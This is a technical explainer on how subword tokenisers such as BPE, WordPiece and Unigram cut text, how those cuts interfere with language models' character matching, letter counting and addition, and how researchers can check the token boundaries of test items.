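# How subword tokenisation splits or merges the characters a task depends on, and how to test for it in language-model experiments

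## How a tokeniser turns characters into tokens

A language model is a program that, after training on a large body of text, predicts how a given text continues. It calculates with numbers, so another program, the tokeniser, must first turn the text into numbers. The tokeniser does this by cutting the text into tokens, a step called tokenisation. A token is a chunk of text, from one byte to a whole word or more, that the model receives as a single numbered symbol. The full set of tokens is the tokeniser's vocabulary. The tokeniser also joins the model's output tokens back into text.

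Nearly all current language models use subword tokens, which range from single characters to full words, as a compromise between whole-word and single-character vocabularies. A vocabulary of whole words is always incomplete, because people keep producing new names, compounds and misspellings. A vocabulary of single characters covers everything, but it splits every text into several times as many tokens. Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval*, a study of tokeniser evaluation, that longer sequences require much more computation in both training and use.

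The places where a tokeniser splits text matter when a researcher sets a task on characters, such as counting the r's in a word, adding two long numbers, or finding the item in a list that begins with a given pair of letters. The group of characters that a task treats as one thing is its task unit. In the list example, the unit is the pair of letters. A unit is intact if it forms exactly one token that contains no other characters. Whether a unit is intact depends on the tokeniser's rules and on the neighbouring characters.

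### Byte-pair encoding

The most common way to build a tokeniser is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) introduced it to language processing. Translation systems then had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words poorly. BPE let them represent any word with a vocabulary of fixed size. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenisation, BPE became widespread in language modelling only when GPT and BERT, two influential 2018 models, used subword tokens.

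To build a BPE tokeniser, a program splits every word in a training text into single characters and counts how often each pair of adjacent symbols occurs. It merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever that pair occurs, records the merge as a rule, and counts again. The designer decides only how many times to repeat this process. The finished vocabulary contains the original characters plus one new symbol for each merge.

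Sennrich and colleagues give a short program that learns merge rules from a tiny text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word ends with an end-of-word mark, written here as a dot. At the start, "e" is followed by "s" nine times, and no pair is more frequent, so the first rule joins them into "es". The next rules build "est", "est·", "lo", "low", "ne", "new", "newest·", "low·" and "wi", in that order. The eleven starting symbols and ten merges give a vocabulary of 21.

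The pair "we" never becomes a token in this example, although it initially occurs eight times, more often than "lo". The first merge joins the "e" of "newest" to the "s" after it, which leaves only the two occurrences of "we" in "lower". The algorithm chooses each merge by frequency, and each merge changes the frequencies it uses to choose the next one.

To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters again and applies the stored rules in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" does not appear in the tiny text, but the rules build "low" and "est·", so it becomes [low, est·]. The word "low" on its own becomes the single token "low·", a different vocabulary entry from the "low" inside "lowest". The word "lower" becomes [low, e, r, ·] because no rule joins "e" and "r". The tokeniser therefore keeps common strings whole and splits rare ones into fragments, as Kudo (2018) observes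 in *Subword Regularization*.

Because the rules apply in a fixed order, an earlier merge can prevent a later one. For example, if the first rule joins "a" and "b" and the second joins "b" and "c", the tokeniser turns "abc" into "ab" and "c".

| Step | "abc" | "xbc" | "abcbc" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a, b, c | x, b, c | a, b, c, b, c |
| Rule 1: join a and b | ab, c | x, b, c | ab, c, b, c |
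| Rule 2: join b and c | ab, c | x, bc | ab, c, bc |

In "abc", the first rule joins "a" and "b", so the second rule cannot join "b" to "c", and a token boundary falls between them. In "xbc", the first rule does not apply, and the second makes "bc" one token. The string "abcbc" contains both cases, because its first "bc" is split and its second is whole. If a task treats "bc" as a unit, the tokeniser will split that unit in some places and not in others, depending on the character to its left, and a person reading the strings would not notice. The order of the rules also matters. If the tokeniser had learned to join "b" and "c" first, "abc" would become [a, bc].

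Current tokenisers usually start from bytes, whereas Sennrich and colleagues started from characters. A byte is the basic unit of computer storage. An English letter takes one byte, a Chinese character three or four and an emoji four, so a token can hold only part of a character. Starting from bytes also lets a tokeniser encode any text. *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) describes the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as among the first to need no "unknown" symbol for text outside the vocabulary.

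### The cuts that come before merging

Before applying any merge rules, the tokeniser cuts the text by fixed patterns that recognise spaces, digits and punctuation, a step called pretokenisation. Merges never cross these cuts. Sennrich and colleagues had already stopped merges at word boundaries for speed. Tiktoken, the library that OpenAI publishes for its own models, first sets aside special tokens, such as the end-of-document marker, which are never split. It then cuts the remaining text into word-like pieces. Each piece that is in the vocabulary becomes one token, and the tokeniser runs byte-level BPE inside each of the others.

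The patterns in tokenisers of this kind usually attach a space to the word that follows it. The last piece of "He came in February" is therefore " February", and the merges learned from ordinary sentences produce a token that begins with a space. At the start of a text, or directly after a bracket or quotation mark, the same word has no space in front of it and needs a different token or several. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives "February" as a case where both forms are in the vocabulary under separate numbers. The first word of a prompt can therefore be an exception to the claim in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that BPE always represents the same whitespace-delimited word by the same tokens, which holds when both words follow a space. Some tokenisers also add a space at the beginning of the input. Gemma, Google's family of open models,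 does not, so a program that adds one changes the first token of every text.

The tokeniser of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, splits digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left. Zheng and colleagues show that it cuts 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, where a person would write 1,000,000. Adding a digit to the front of a number also moves the cuts, so 234 is a single token but 1234 becomes 123 and 4. Merging cannot join digits across these cuts, because the tokeniser makes them before merging begins.

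Gemma 3's vocabulary contains 6,410 pieces that the tokeniser matches exactly before it merges anything, including runs of spaces, line breaks and web-page tags. Hugging Face's *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)*, a readable copy of that vocabulary, reports that a program without the information about which pieces these are produced the wrong tokens for 11.0% of 1,380 test documents of English and source code. An experimenter who wants to know the tokens therefore needs the model's exact tokeniser.

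### WordPiece and Unigram

BPE has two well-known relatives, which can place boundaries differently even when the vocabulary is the same. Schuster and Nakajima devised the first, WordPiece, in 2012 for Japanese and Korean, slightly before BPE was used in language processing, and BERT later used it. Like BPE, WordPiece builds its vocabulary by merging pairs step by step, but it chooses pairs by how much they raise the likelihood of the training text instead of by frequency. Encoding doesn't use the merges. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the encoder splits the text into words, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, removes it, and repeats on what is left. The word "johanson" may become [johan, ##son], where ## marks a piece from inside a word. If no entry matches some remainder, the whole word becomes the "unknown"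 symbol.

WordPiece places token boundaries by longest match, while BPE places them by applying its merge rules in order. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) points out that longest-match encoding works with any subword vocabulary, so the two methods can be compared directly on the same one. For example, if a vocabulary contains "ab", "bc" and the single letters (ignoring WordPiece's hash signs), a BPE tokeniser that learned "bc" before "ab" splits "abc" into [a, bc]. Longest match starts from the left, finds "ab", and gives [ab, c].

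Unigram, which Kudo introduced, drops merge rules entirely. Every token has a probability, and the score of a possible cut is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

The tokeniser splits text in the way that scores highest. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with a large set of candidate strings and estimates their probabilities. It drops the strings whose removal least worsens the fit to the training text, then repeats the estimation and removal until the set is small enough. It always keeps single characters.

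Suppose a Unigram tokeniser has p(ab) = 0.2, p(bc) = 0.3, p(a) = 0.2, and p(b), p(c) and p(x) = 0.1 each. For "abc", the cut [ab, c] scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, [a, bc] scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and [a, b, c] scores 0.002. Unigram picks [a, bc], and for "xbc" it picks [x, bc], so "bc" is intact in both strings. With other probabilities, it could pick [ab, c] for "abc" and split "bc". Unigram compares all the cuts of a piece, so each boundary depends on the whole piece. With any of the three methods, the characters around a task unit can change how the tokeniser cuts it.

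### What the model receives

After splitting the text, the tokeniser replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a long list of values adjusted during training, and calculates with these vectors from then on. In the notes to its tokeniser library, OpenAI describes the input as "a sequence of numbers", so it contains no letters. The number for "bc" does not contain the numbers for "b" and "c", and its vector has no entry that lists those letters.

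Kudo illustrates this with "Hello world" (an underscore stands for a space). It can be split into [_Hell, o, _world], with the numbers 13586, 137 and 255, or into [_H, ello, _world], with 320, 7363 and 255. The text is the same, but the two inputs share only their last number. The input does not include a token's letters, so any connection between "ello" and its letters has to come from training, for example from texts that spell words out or break them up in different ways. Models do learn a good deal of this, as Zheng and colleagues found when they gave instruction-trained models text in unusual tokens.

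One text usually has many possible token sequences. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between them, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide the string. For " cat", which has four characters including the space, there are at most eight, from the single token to four separate characters. The actual number depends on which pieces the vocabulary contains, but it grows exponentially with length. The tokeniser always produces the same sequence for the same text, called the canonical tokenisation. Any other sequence from the same vocabulary that spells the same text is a non-canonical tokenisation.

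Most models use a deterministic tokeniser and so train almost entirely on canonical sequences. Kudo instead sampled different segmentations of each sentence during training so that translation systems would cope better with variation. A vocabulary can also contain entries that never appear in canonical sequences. Sennrich and colleagues found "safeguar" in theirs, an intermediate step in building "safeguard", because every occurrence of it had been merged into the full word.

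Non-canonical sequences can still appear in a model's output, because the model emits tokens one at a time and nothing forces it to choose the canonical ones. Ayoobi and colleagues asked open models to replace marked words in news articles, in more than 11,000 trials. In some trials, the models returned the same word in different tokens. "Unbelievable", for instance, is a single token, but one model wrote it as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Some of these cases may instead be due to the square brackets used to mark the words. A word directly after a bracket has no leading space, so its canonical token can change once the bracket is removed. In either case, a researcher cannot tell from the saved text which tokens the model wrote, and the tokeniser splits the text afresh when it is fed back in.

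### Tokenisers in current models

BPE dominates among the model families of 2026, although developers disclose different amounts about their versions of it. OpenAI publishes its tokenisers as code. Jain (2026) describes *tiktoken 0.14.0*, released in August 2026, as a BPE tokeniser for OpenAI's models and uses GPT-4o and the vocabulary o200k_base in the examples. The documentation of an independent version of the library, Docs.rs' *tiktoken rs*, lists o200k_base for GPT-5 as well. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the same merges and pretokenisation pattern but different special tokens, according to the change log of another independent version, Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026). For newer models such as GPT-6.2, experimenters should look up the vocabulary by model name, which the library allows, rather than assume it is unchanged.

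Google's Gemini models, from 2.0 to 3, share the 262,144-token tokeniser of the open Gemma 3 models, according to Docs.rs' *gemini tokenizer*, an independent version of Google's own software. Ayoobi and colleagues call the tokeniser's method Unigram, but the readable copy of the vocabulary describes pieces that merge in order of their scores, which is how BPE works. The vocabulary file is the better evidence. Google built the tokeniser with SentencePiece, a library that offers both methods, which may explain the confusion. Gemma 4 keeps the same merges and reassigns 6,206 special markers.

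Among open models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 use byte-level BPE, and Mistral uses a BPE variant called Tekken.

Anthropic is the least open of these developers on this point. Its documentation page *Token counting* states that the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2 share a tokeniser introduced with Claude Opus 4.7. This tokeniser produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same prompt than the tokeniser of earlier models, so two generations of Claude can receive the same test item split differently. The company's counting service returns the total number of tokens in a message but not the token boundaries, which a researcher must infer.

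### Confounders and control conditions

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether her pupils can do long division. She projects ten problems in small print, and the pupils at the back do badly. They may be weak at division or unable to read the numbers. Print size is a confounder, a factor other than the one under study that could produce the same result. To find out, she sets the same problems again in large print and keeps the time, room and seats the same. This second test is a control condition, a version of the experiment that changes or removes the suspected confounder and keeps the rest the same. If the back row's marks rise, the small print explains at least part of the poor result. If they stay the same, print size is probably not the cause.

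Token boundaries can cause a language model to fail a task on characters. The problem is hard to spot because the text on a researcher's screen looks the same wherever the tokeniser has cut it.

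## How token boundaries interfere with matching, counting and arithmetic

In a pointer-following task, part of each item determines which item comes next. For example, if the last two letters of each item in the list "kqbc bcxw xwpf" point to the item that begins with them, a solver goes from "kqbc" to "bcxw" to "xwpf". A person can do this by eye because "bc" looks the same at the end of one item as at the start of another, but a language model receives tokens, and "bc" may be one token, two tokens, part of a larger token, or a different token in each place.

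### How attention finds an earlier token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token in the text and update these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

Attention works by comparing vectors. At each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from the current vector. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i with the key at every position j up to i, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

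weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

This leaves out a constant that scales the products. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. If one earlier key matches the query much better than the others, it gets nearly all the weight, and the model in effect copies information from that position. A layer has many attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values.

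Some heads use this process to continue a repeated pattern, as Olsson and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This takes two steps:

1. In an early layer, a head at B's position copies in the identity of the token before it, so B's vector now includes a record that A preceded it.
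2. In a later layer, a head at the second A computes a query that fits this record. The weight falls on B, and the head copies B into the prediction.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A have nothing in common until the first step gives B a record of its neighbour.

Comparing the two A's is easy when both are the same token, because the model starts from the same vector in both places. A pointer-following task needs a similar comparison between the letters that end one item and the letters that begin another.

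Models also have heads that match larger units. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They found token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. They disabled each kind by replacing its output with its average output on ordinary documents. Without token induction heads, the models could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but they could still translate words and give synonyms. Without concept induction heads, the models got worse at translation and synonyms but not at copying. The separation was less clear in one model, Pythia-6.9b.

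Items such as "kqbc" have no meaning, so a chain of them resembles the random lists. A model probably has to follow the chain token by token, which is the method that token boundaries affect most.

### Split, merged and space-marked units

The table shows four ways in which a tokeniser could cut "kqbc bcxw". The cuts are invented, and an underscore stands for a space.

| What happens to "bc" | Tokens | What the model can compare |
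|---|---|---|
| Intact in both places | [kq, bc, _, bc, xw] | One symbol with the same symbol |
| Split | [kq, b, c, _, b, c, xw] | Two symbols in order with two symbols in order |
| Merged with its neighbours | [kqb, c, _bcx, w] | Nothing that stands for "bc" in either place |
| Marked by a space | [kq, bc, _bc, xw] | Two different symbols |

**Split units.** When the tokeniser splits "bc" into [b, c], matching only the last token finds every "c" in the list. A list of 50 four-letter items has 200 letters, so if the letters are random and each is its own token, each letter occurs about eight times, but the pair "bc" may occur only in the two places where the task needs it. To find the right place, the model must combine "c" with the "b" before it in both of the places being compared. This is possible, since Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head allows it to match several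 recent tokens as well as the current one, but it takes more computation than matching one symbol.

Models often rebuild split words in their early layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama 2's tokeniser keeps whole and gave each to the model twice, once as a single token and once artificially split in two. They then compared the model's vectors for the two versions near the final layer. In the fifth of splits where the vectors were most similar, the model's top prediction for the next token matched that of the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the fifth where they were least similar.

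The results varied by word. The model rebuilt "folder" from [fo, lder] but not "food" from [fo, od]. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into [_advance, d], the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

Copying parts of the computation from a successful run into a failed one showed how the model combines the pieces of a word. Attention in the second layer carries information from the first piece to the last, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece. Copying that layer's attention output alone closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. Twelve models from eight families showed the same two stages, spread over one to ten layers. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports a similar process for text split into single characters, in which attention among a word's characters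 in early layers combines them into a representation of the word.

All this evidence concerns real words, for which the model has learned representations that it can rebuild from badly split tokens. It may have no such representation for a random pair such as "bc", so a model that handles badly split prose well could still fail to match badly split random letters.

**Merged units.** When letters from two units share a token, neither unit has its own token. For example, if "cats" is followed by "tsar", a tokeniser may keep each word whole. To match the "ts" that ends the first word and begins the second, the model must recall how each token is spelled, because the prompt doesn't include the spelling.

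A model's internal vectors hold some information about the characters in a token. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these vectors as input, to decide whether one token's text lies inside another's, as "ome" lies inside "some". With vectors from GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, the probe scored 86.6 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. With random vectors it scored 70.0, because some strings are so common inside other tokens that guessing they are present is often right.

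Token boundaries can also make a task easier. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a puzzle in which a model must find a hidden word in a string of 24 letters. They wrote the hidden words backwards because a tokeniser would tend to make a forward word a single token and so reveal it. For example, "augustmacaronihsilgneerg" contains "green" and "english" backwards. Token boundaries can therefore make high scores on character tasks misleading, as well as low ones.

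**Space-marked units.** Many tokenisers include a preceding space in the token. "bc" usually follows a space at the start of an item but not at the end, so with these tokenisers the model receives [_bc] at the start and [bc] at the end, which are separate vocabulary entries. Only [bc] is an intact unit in the strict sense, because [_bc] includes an extra character.

The model can match the two only if training has made their vectors similar in a way that an attention head can use. Training has usually done this for common words. For example, Feucht and colleagues' models could match English words to their upper-case forms, which are different tokens. For a rare pair of letters, training may have done little to connect the two tokens.

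The space can also help, since [_bc] occurs only at the start of an item and so shows which occurrence the solver should jump to. The first item has no leading space if nothing precedes it. A list that opens with "bcxw" would begin with the plain token [bc], which exactly matches the clue at the end of "kqbc", while every other jump would require matching two different tokens. If accuracy were higher for jumps to the first item, a researcher might attribute this to the item's position when the cause was the missing space.

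### Counting letters and finding positions

Matching compares two things that are both in the prompt, but when a task is to count the letters in a word or name its fourth letter, the prompt does not contain the answer in any form. A tokeniser that cuts "strawberry" into [str, aw, berry] gives the model three token IDs. To count the r's, the model must have learned how many each token contains (one, none and two) and add them. People can easily miscount letters across tokens too. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez et al., 2025) prints the tokens as "str", "raw" and "berry", which together contain four r's and spell "strrawberry".

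Models learn a good deal about spelling without being given the letters in each token. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to spell a token using only its embedding, the vector the model looks up before its first layer. After training on 32,000 tokens, the probe exactly spelled 31.8% of 1,000 unseen tokens for RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% for GPT2-Medium, both from 2019. With random vectors it spelled none. Some of the success came from similar words in the training set, since a probe that has seen "dog" can guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed close neighbours and words with the same dictionary form from the training set, the scores fell to 17.7% and 16.5%.

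Kaushal and Mahowald ran a simpler test of whether a probe could tell from a token's vector if the token contained a particular letter. The probe's F1 score was 93.7 with GPT-J's vectors and 48.4 with random ones, where chance is about 50. It did slightly better on short tokens and on letters near the start of a token, and no better on common tokens than on rare ones. Kaushal and Mahowald attribute the letter information in the vectors partly to links between letters and grammar, such as the many adverbs that end in "y", and partly to tokenisers splitting related strings in different ways.

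These two studies looked only at vocabulary vectors, so they could not show what a model works out in later layers. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested four complete models of about seven billion parameters each. The test used tokens from each model's vocabulary that begin a word and consist of at least five lowercase letters, between 6,130 and 47,833 per model. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a new token to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens perfectly and Amber-6.7B spelled 58.86%, though these figures are not directly comparable because each model has its own vocabulary. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but was still above 70% at the fifth.

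Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to find where the letters come from. For the three models with larger vocabularies, a probe on the vocabulary vector identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but later letters much less often. Accuracy on the later letters jumped partway through the layers, at about 45% of the depth in LLaMA3-8B. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled was strongest at the same layer as the jump.

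This suggests that the model retrieves most letters as it writes, using the letters it has already written to find its place in the word. It would also explain why, in earlier work that Hiraoka and Inui discuss, models that spell a word fluently often cannot name the letter at a given position in it. A model that writes a word out before counting its letters therefore has an easier task than one that must give the number at once. But the study covered only single English tokens, and a probe can show that information is present in a vector without showing that the model uses it.

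Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it was wrong on 15.25% of them. After fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, on a separate set of words labelled with their r counts, it was wrong on 0.74%. Fine-tuning did not change the tokeniser, so the task was possible with the same tokens, but they made it depend on knowledge that the model only partly had. The model trained on r's also improved at counting m's, with its error rate falling from 11.77% to 1.60%, but hardly improved at counting a's. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Conde and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could already count letters reliably.

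### Adding numbers grouped from the left

People add numbers by lining them up from the right, so that units stand under units and tens under tens, but some tokenisers group digits in threes from the left. In a number with n digits, the k-th full group of three must then be multiplied by 10ⁿ⁻³ᵏ to give its true value. The group 123 stands for 123 in "123", for 1,230 in "1234" and for 12,300 in "12345". *IGC* (2025) explains in a study of Llama 3.1 8B that a digit's place value therefore depends on the length of the whole number, which the model cannot determine from the token alone.

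In the sum 12345 + 678, the tokeniser splits the first number into [123, 45] and keeps the second as [678]. The hundreds digit is the last digit of the token 123 but the first digit of the token 678, so the model must separate the digits within both tokens to add the hundreds. If it adds the first tokens of the two numbers directly, it adds 123 hundreds to 678 units. Grouping digits from the right would split 12345 into [12, 345], and 345 and 678 would then cover the same place values.

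If two numbers' lengths differ by a multiple of three, their token boundaries line up, but one number is shifted by one or more whole tokens. Numbers of the same length line up directly, but the answer doesn't line up with them if it has an extra digit. For example, in 61234 + 51234 = 112468, the inputs are split into [612, 34] and [512, 34] and the answer into [112, 468], so the boundary falls before the last two digits of each input but before the last three digits of the answer.

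In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of digit grouping in the errors of models from 2024 and 2025. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and had each model write only the sum. They counted an error as a misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched the sum obtained by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places, a match that would almost never occur by chance.

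Two patterns connected misalignments to tokens:

- GPT-5, whose tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, and so left no shorter group at the end.
- The most common shift was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models, whose tokenisers give each digit its own token.

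The size of the slip thus tended to match the size of the token. Grouping appears to influence when a model misaligns numbers and by how much, but it cannot be the only cause, because the Gemini results show that a model can misalign numbers without any grouping. Misalignment was the most common error for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were instead carrying errors, which tokenisation does not explain. The model carried a one when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors were largely independent of one another. If each column that adds up to 9 or 10 goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n such columns comes out right with probability about (1 − p)ⁿ.

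As with spelling, models can partly overcome the grouping of digits into tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models, whose tokens hold several digits, process each digit position separately inside the network and solved all of the paper's simple addition and subtraction problems. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much better at addition when commas forced the digits to be grouped from the right, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

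### Writing the same word in different tokens

A model can also write a word in different tokens from those it read, because it gives some probability to non-canonical token sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "Hello, world", which has hundreds of possible token sequences. The canonical one was the most probable, and each of the others had a small share of the probability.

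Ayoobi and colleagues make the most ambitious claim about this effect, based on word-replacement trials. They put square brackets around 5% of the words in each news article, excluding very common words such as "the", and asked models to replace only the bracketed words. They say they tested ten open models but list eleven, from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to a Qwen model with 30 billion. They sorted the trials into three classes: "replaced", where the model wrote a new word; "unchanged", where it wrote the old word in the same tokens; and "different", where it wrote the old word in different tokens.

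Ayoobi and colleagues call the "different" cases phantom edits. They suggest that the model treats the word as replaced because its token numbers have changed, although a reader sees the same text. They identify eight patterns, including gaining or losing a leading space, splitting a word into pieces, and splitting an acronym, such as HIV into [H, IV]. In a closer study of Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the "different" cases swapped one token for one other token, mostly by adding or removing a word's leading space. Phantom edits occurred in both large and small models.

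Whether a model treats such a change of tokens as an edit is another matter, and there are two simpler explanations to rule out.

One is sampling noise. Ayoobi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 1.0, at which the program draws each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, so unlikely tokens, including non-canonical ones, sometimes appear. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from models run at the same temperature on tasks with no words to replace. When Llama 3.1 8B, which Ayoobi and colleagues also tested, corrected the spelling of short English texts, 5.5% of its outputs were non-canonical, compared with 0.2% when it rephrased such texts.

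These rates are for whole outputs. If an output has 40 tokens and each carries the same independent risk, a rate of 5.5% means that about one token in 700 goes wrong. Ayoobi and colleagues' rates are for single words, and were high enough that a fall to between 0 and 5% counted as dramatic. The team also excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, which should reduce noise further. Random sampling alone therefore probably explains few of their cases.

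Copying is a stronger rival explanation. If a model copies a bracketed word instead of replacing it, keeping or dropping the brackets determines whether a space comes directly before the word. That can be enough to change the word's canonical token, even though the model has not edited the word. Copying would therefore produce the swaps between forms with and without a space that dominate the Gemma3-4B results. It could also explain some of the splits, because a vocabulary may hold a long word as one token only in the form with a space.

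Chatzi and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o mini translated longer texts into German and wrote a word in non-canonical tokens, it used the same tokens for every later occurrence of the word in 88% of cases. Induction heads would produce this pattern, since they copy earlier token sequences.

To support their reading, Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the output tokens that had appeared in the "different" cases and ran the trials again. The "different" class shrank to between 0 and 5%, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. They conclude that the models had been able to replace the words all along and that the phantom edits had interfered. But blocking the tokens that spell the old word also makes it harder for a model that had merely been copying to repeat that word, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

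The talk of belief also conflicts with Zheng and colleagues' finding that models largely cope with non-canonical tokens in their input. If a model treats [un, bel, ievable] as the word "unbelievable", it has little reason to treat writing those tokens as replacing that word.

A direct test would be to ask the models to copy the same bracketed articles unchanged. If the "different" cases were equally common there, attempts to edit would not explain them. Rerunning the replacement task with the most probable token chosen at every step would remove the sampling noise. Ayoobi and colleagues report neither control, so their trials provide good evidence that output tokens vary but only weak evidence of the cause.

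## Checking the tokens of every test item and choosing strings that behave

An experimenter can find most of these problems before running any model by encoding the test items and comparing the token boundaries with the units the task depends on. This needs only the tokeniser, so it takes little time. It should come before the final choice of strings, which the results often change.

### Writing down the task units

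The check starts with a list of the task's units, which are the character groups that a solver must compare, copy, count or add. In the pointer-following list "kqbc bcxw xwpf", each item has two units: its first two letters, which identify it, and its last two, which point to the next item. A list of 50 items has 100 units. In a letter-counting task, every letter is a unit, so an ordinary word has few or no intact units, and the check mainly shows how much spelling the model must recall. In an addition task, each digit is a unit, and the digits of the two numbers have to line up by place value.

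The experimenter notes where each unit starts and ends in the full prompt. The unit is intact if the tokeniser cuts the text at both of those places and nowhere between them. For example, the unit "bc" in "kqbc" is intact in the tokens [kq, bc]. The tokens [kq, b, c] have an extra cut inside the unit, and [kqb, c] have that extra cut but lack the one before "b". A short program can run this test on thousands of units by adding up the lengths of the tokens. For text beyond plain English letters, it should measure the lengths in bytes, because a token can hold part of a character.

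TokEval, Meister's software for evaluating tokenisers, calculates a similar share for program code, the proportion of names, keywords, operators and other basic elements whose ends both fall on token boundaries. For numbers, it compares the tokeniser's cuts with those that would group the digits in threes from the right. A tokeniser that groups in threes from the left gets every cut right in 123456 but none in 1234567, where it cuts after the third and sixth digits instead of the first and fourth.

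### Encoding the prompt as the model receives it

The experimenter should encode the whole prompt, because the characters around a unit can change how the tokeniser cuts it. Encoding each test string separately puts it at the start of a text, where it may never appear in the experiment. Spaces, quotation marks, line breaks and capitals can all change the tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* warns that an encoding can represent "red" and "Red" differently. If a task asks the model to match "Red" at the start of a sentence with "red" later on, the two may share no tokens.

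Any solved examples in the prompt need the same check. If the tokeniser keeps the units whole in the examples but splits them in the test item, the examples demonstrate an easier task than the one that follows.

Chat models also receive a chat template, a wrapper of special tokens that marks who wrote each message and where it begins and ends. Open models come with their template, so the experimenter can apply it and encode the result. The wrapper is harder to reproduce for hosted models. OpenAI notes that its token counts include formatting tokens that might not appear in text encoded locally. The experimenter can keep the test items from touching the wrapper by putting a fixed line of instructions before them and another after them.

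Each model needs its own tokeniser, and it is possible to choose the wrong one without any warning. OpenAI's tiktoken library has a function that takes a model's name and returns its encoding (OpenAI's word for a particular tokeniser). According to a copy of the source code on Gemfury, a package host, the function first looks for the exact name. If that fails, it accepts any name that begins like a known one, and a comment in the code warns that this can match models that do not exist, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo-FAKE". The function may therefore return an encoding for a new model even if OpenAI has not confirmed it.

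OpenAI's token-counting service allows a stronger check. The experimenter encodes a few hundred odd strings locally, sends the same strings to the service, and subtracts the local count from the service's count for each string. If the difference varies between strings, the encoding is wrong, because the right encoding leaves only the formatting tokens, whose number is constant.

Another useful check is whether decoding the tokens gives back exactly the original text, which is one of the sixteen automatic checks in Meister's software. If the tokeniser changes the text, for example by adding a space, every later position shifts and the test for intact units checks the wrong positions.

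### Three numbers for each set of items

Three numbers summarise the result for each model:

- the share of intact units, which is the number of intact units divided by the number of units;
- characters per token, which is the total number of characters divided by the total number of tokens;
- the share of items with no broken unit.

The table applies them to six strings under cl100k_base, the tokeniser of GPT-4. The tokens for the first two come from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), which prints the tokens of "tiktoken is great!". Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) built the other four in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter token. The example task treats the first three letters of each string as one unit and the remaining letters as another. An underscore stands for a space.

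| String | Tokens | First three letters | Remaining letters | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiktoken | [t, ik, token] | Split | Intact | 2.7 |
| _great | [_great] | Merged | Merged | 6.0 |
| paywall | [pay, wall] | Intact | Intact | 3.5 |
| shrines | [shr, ines] | Intact | Intact | 3.5 |
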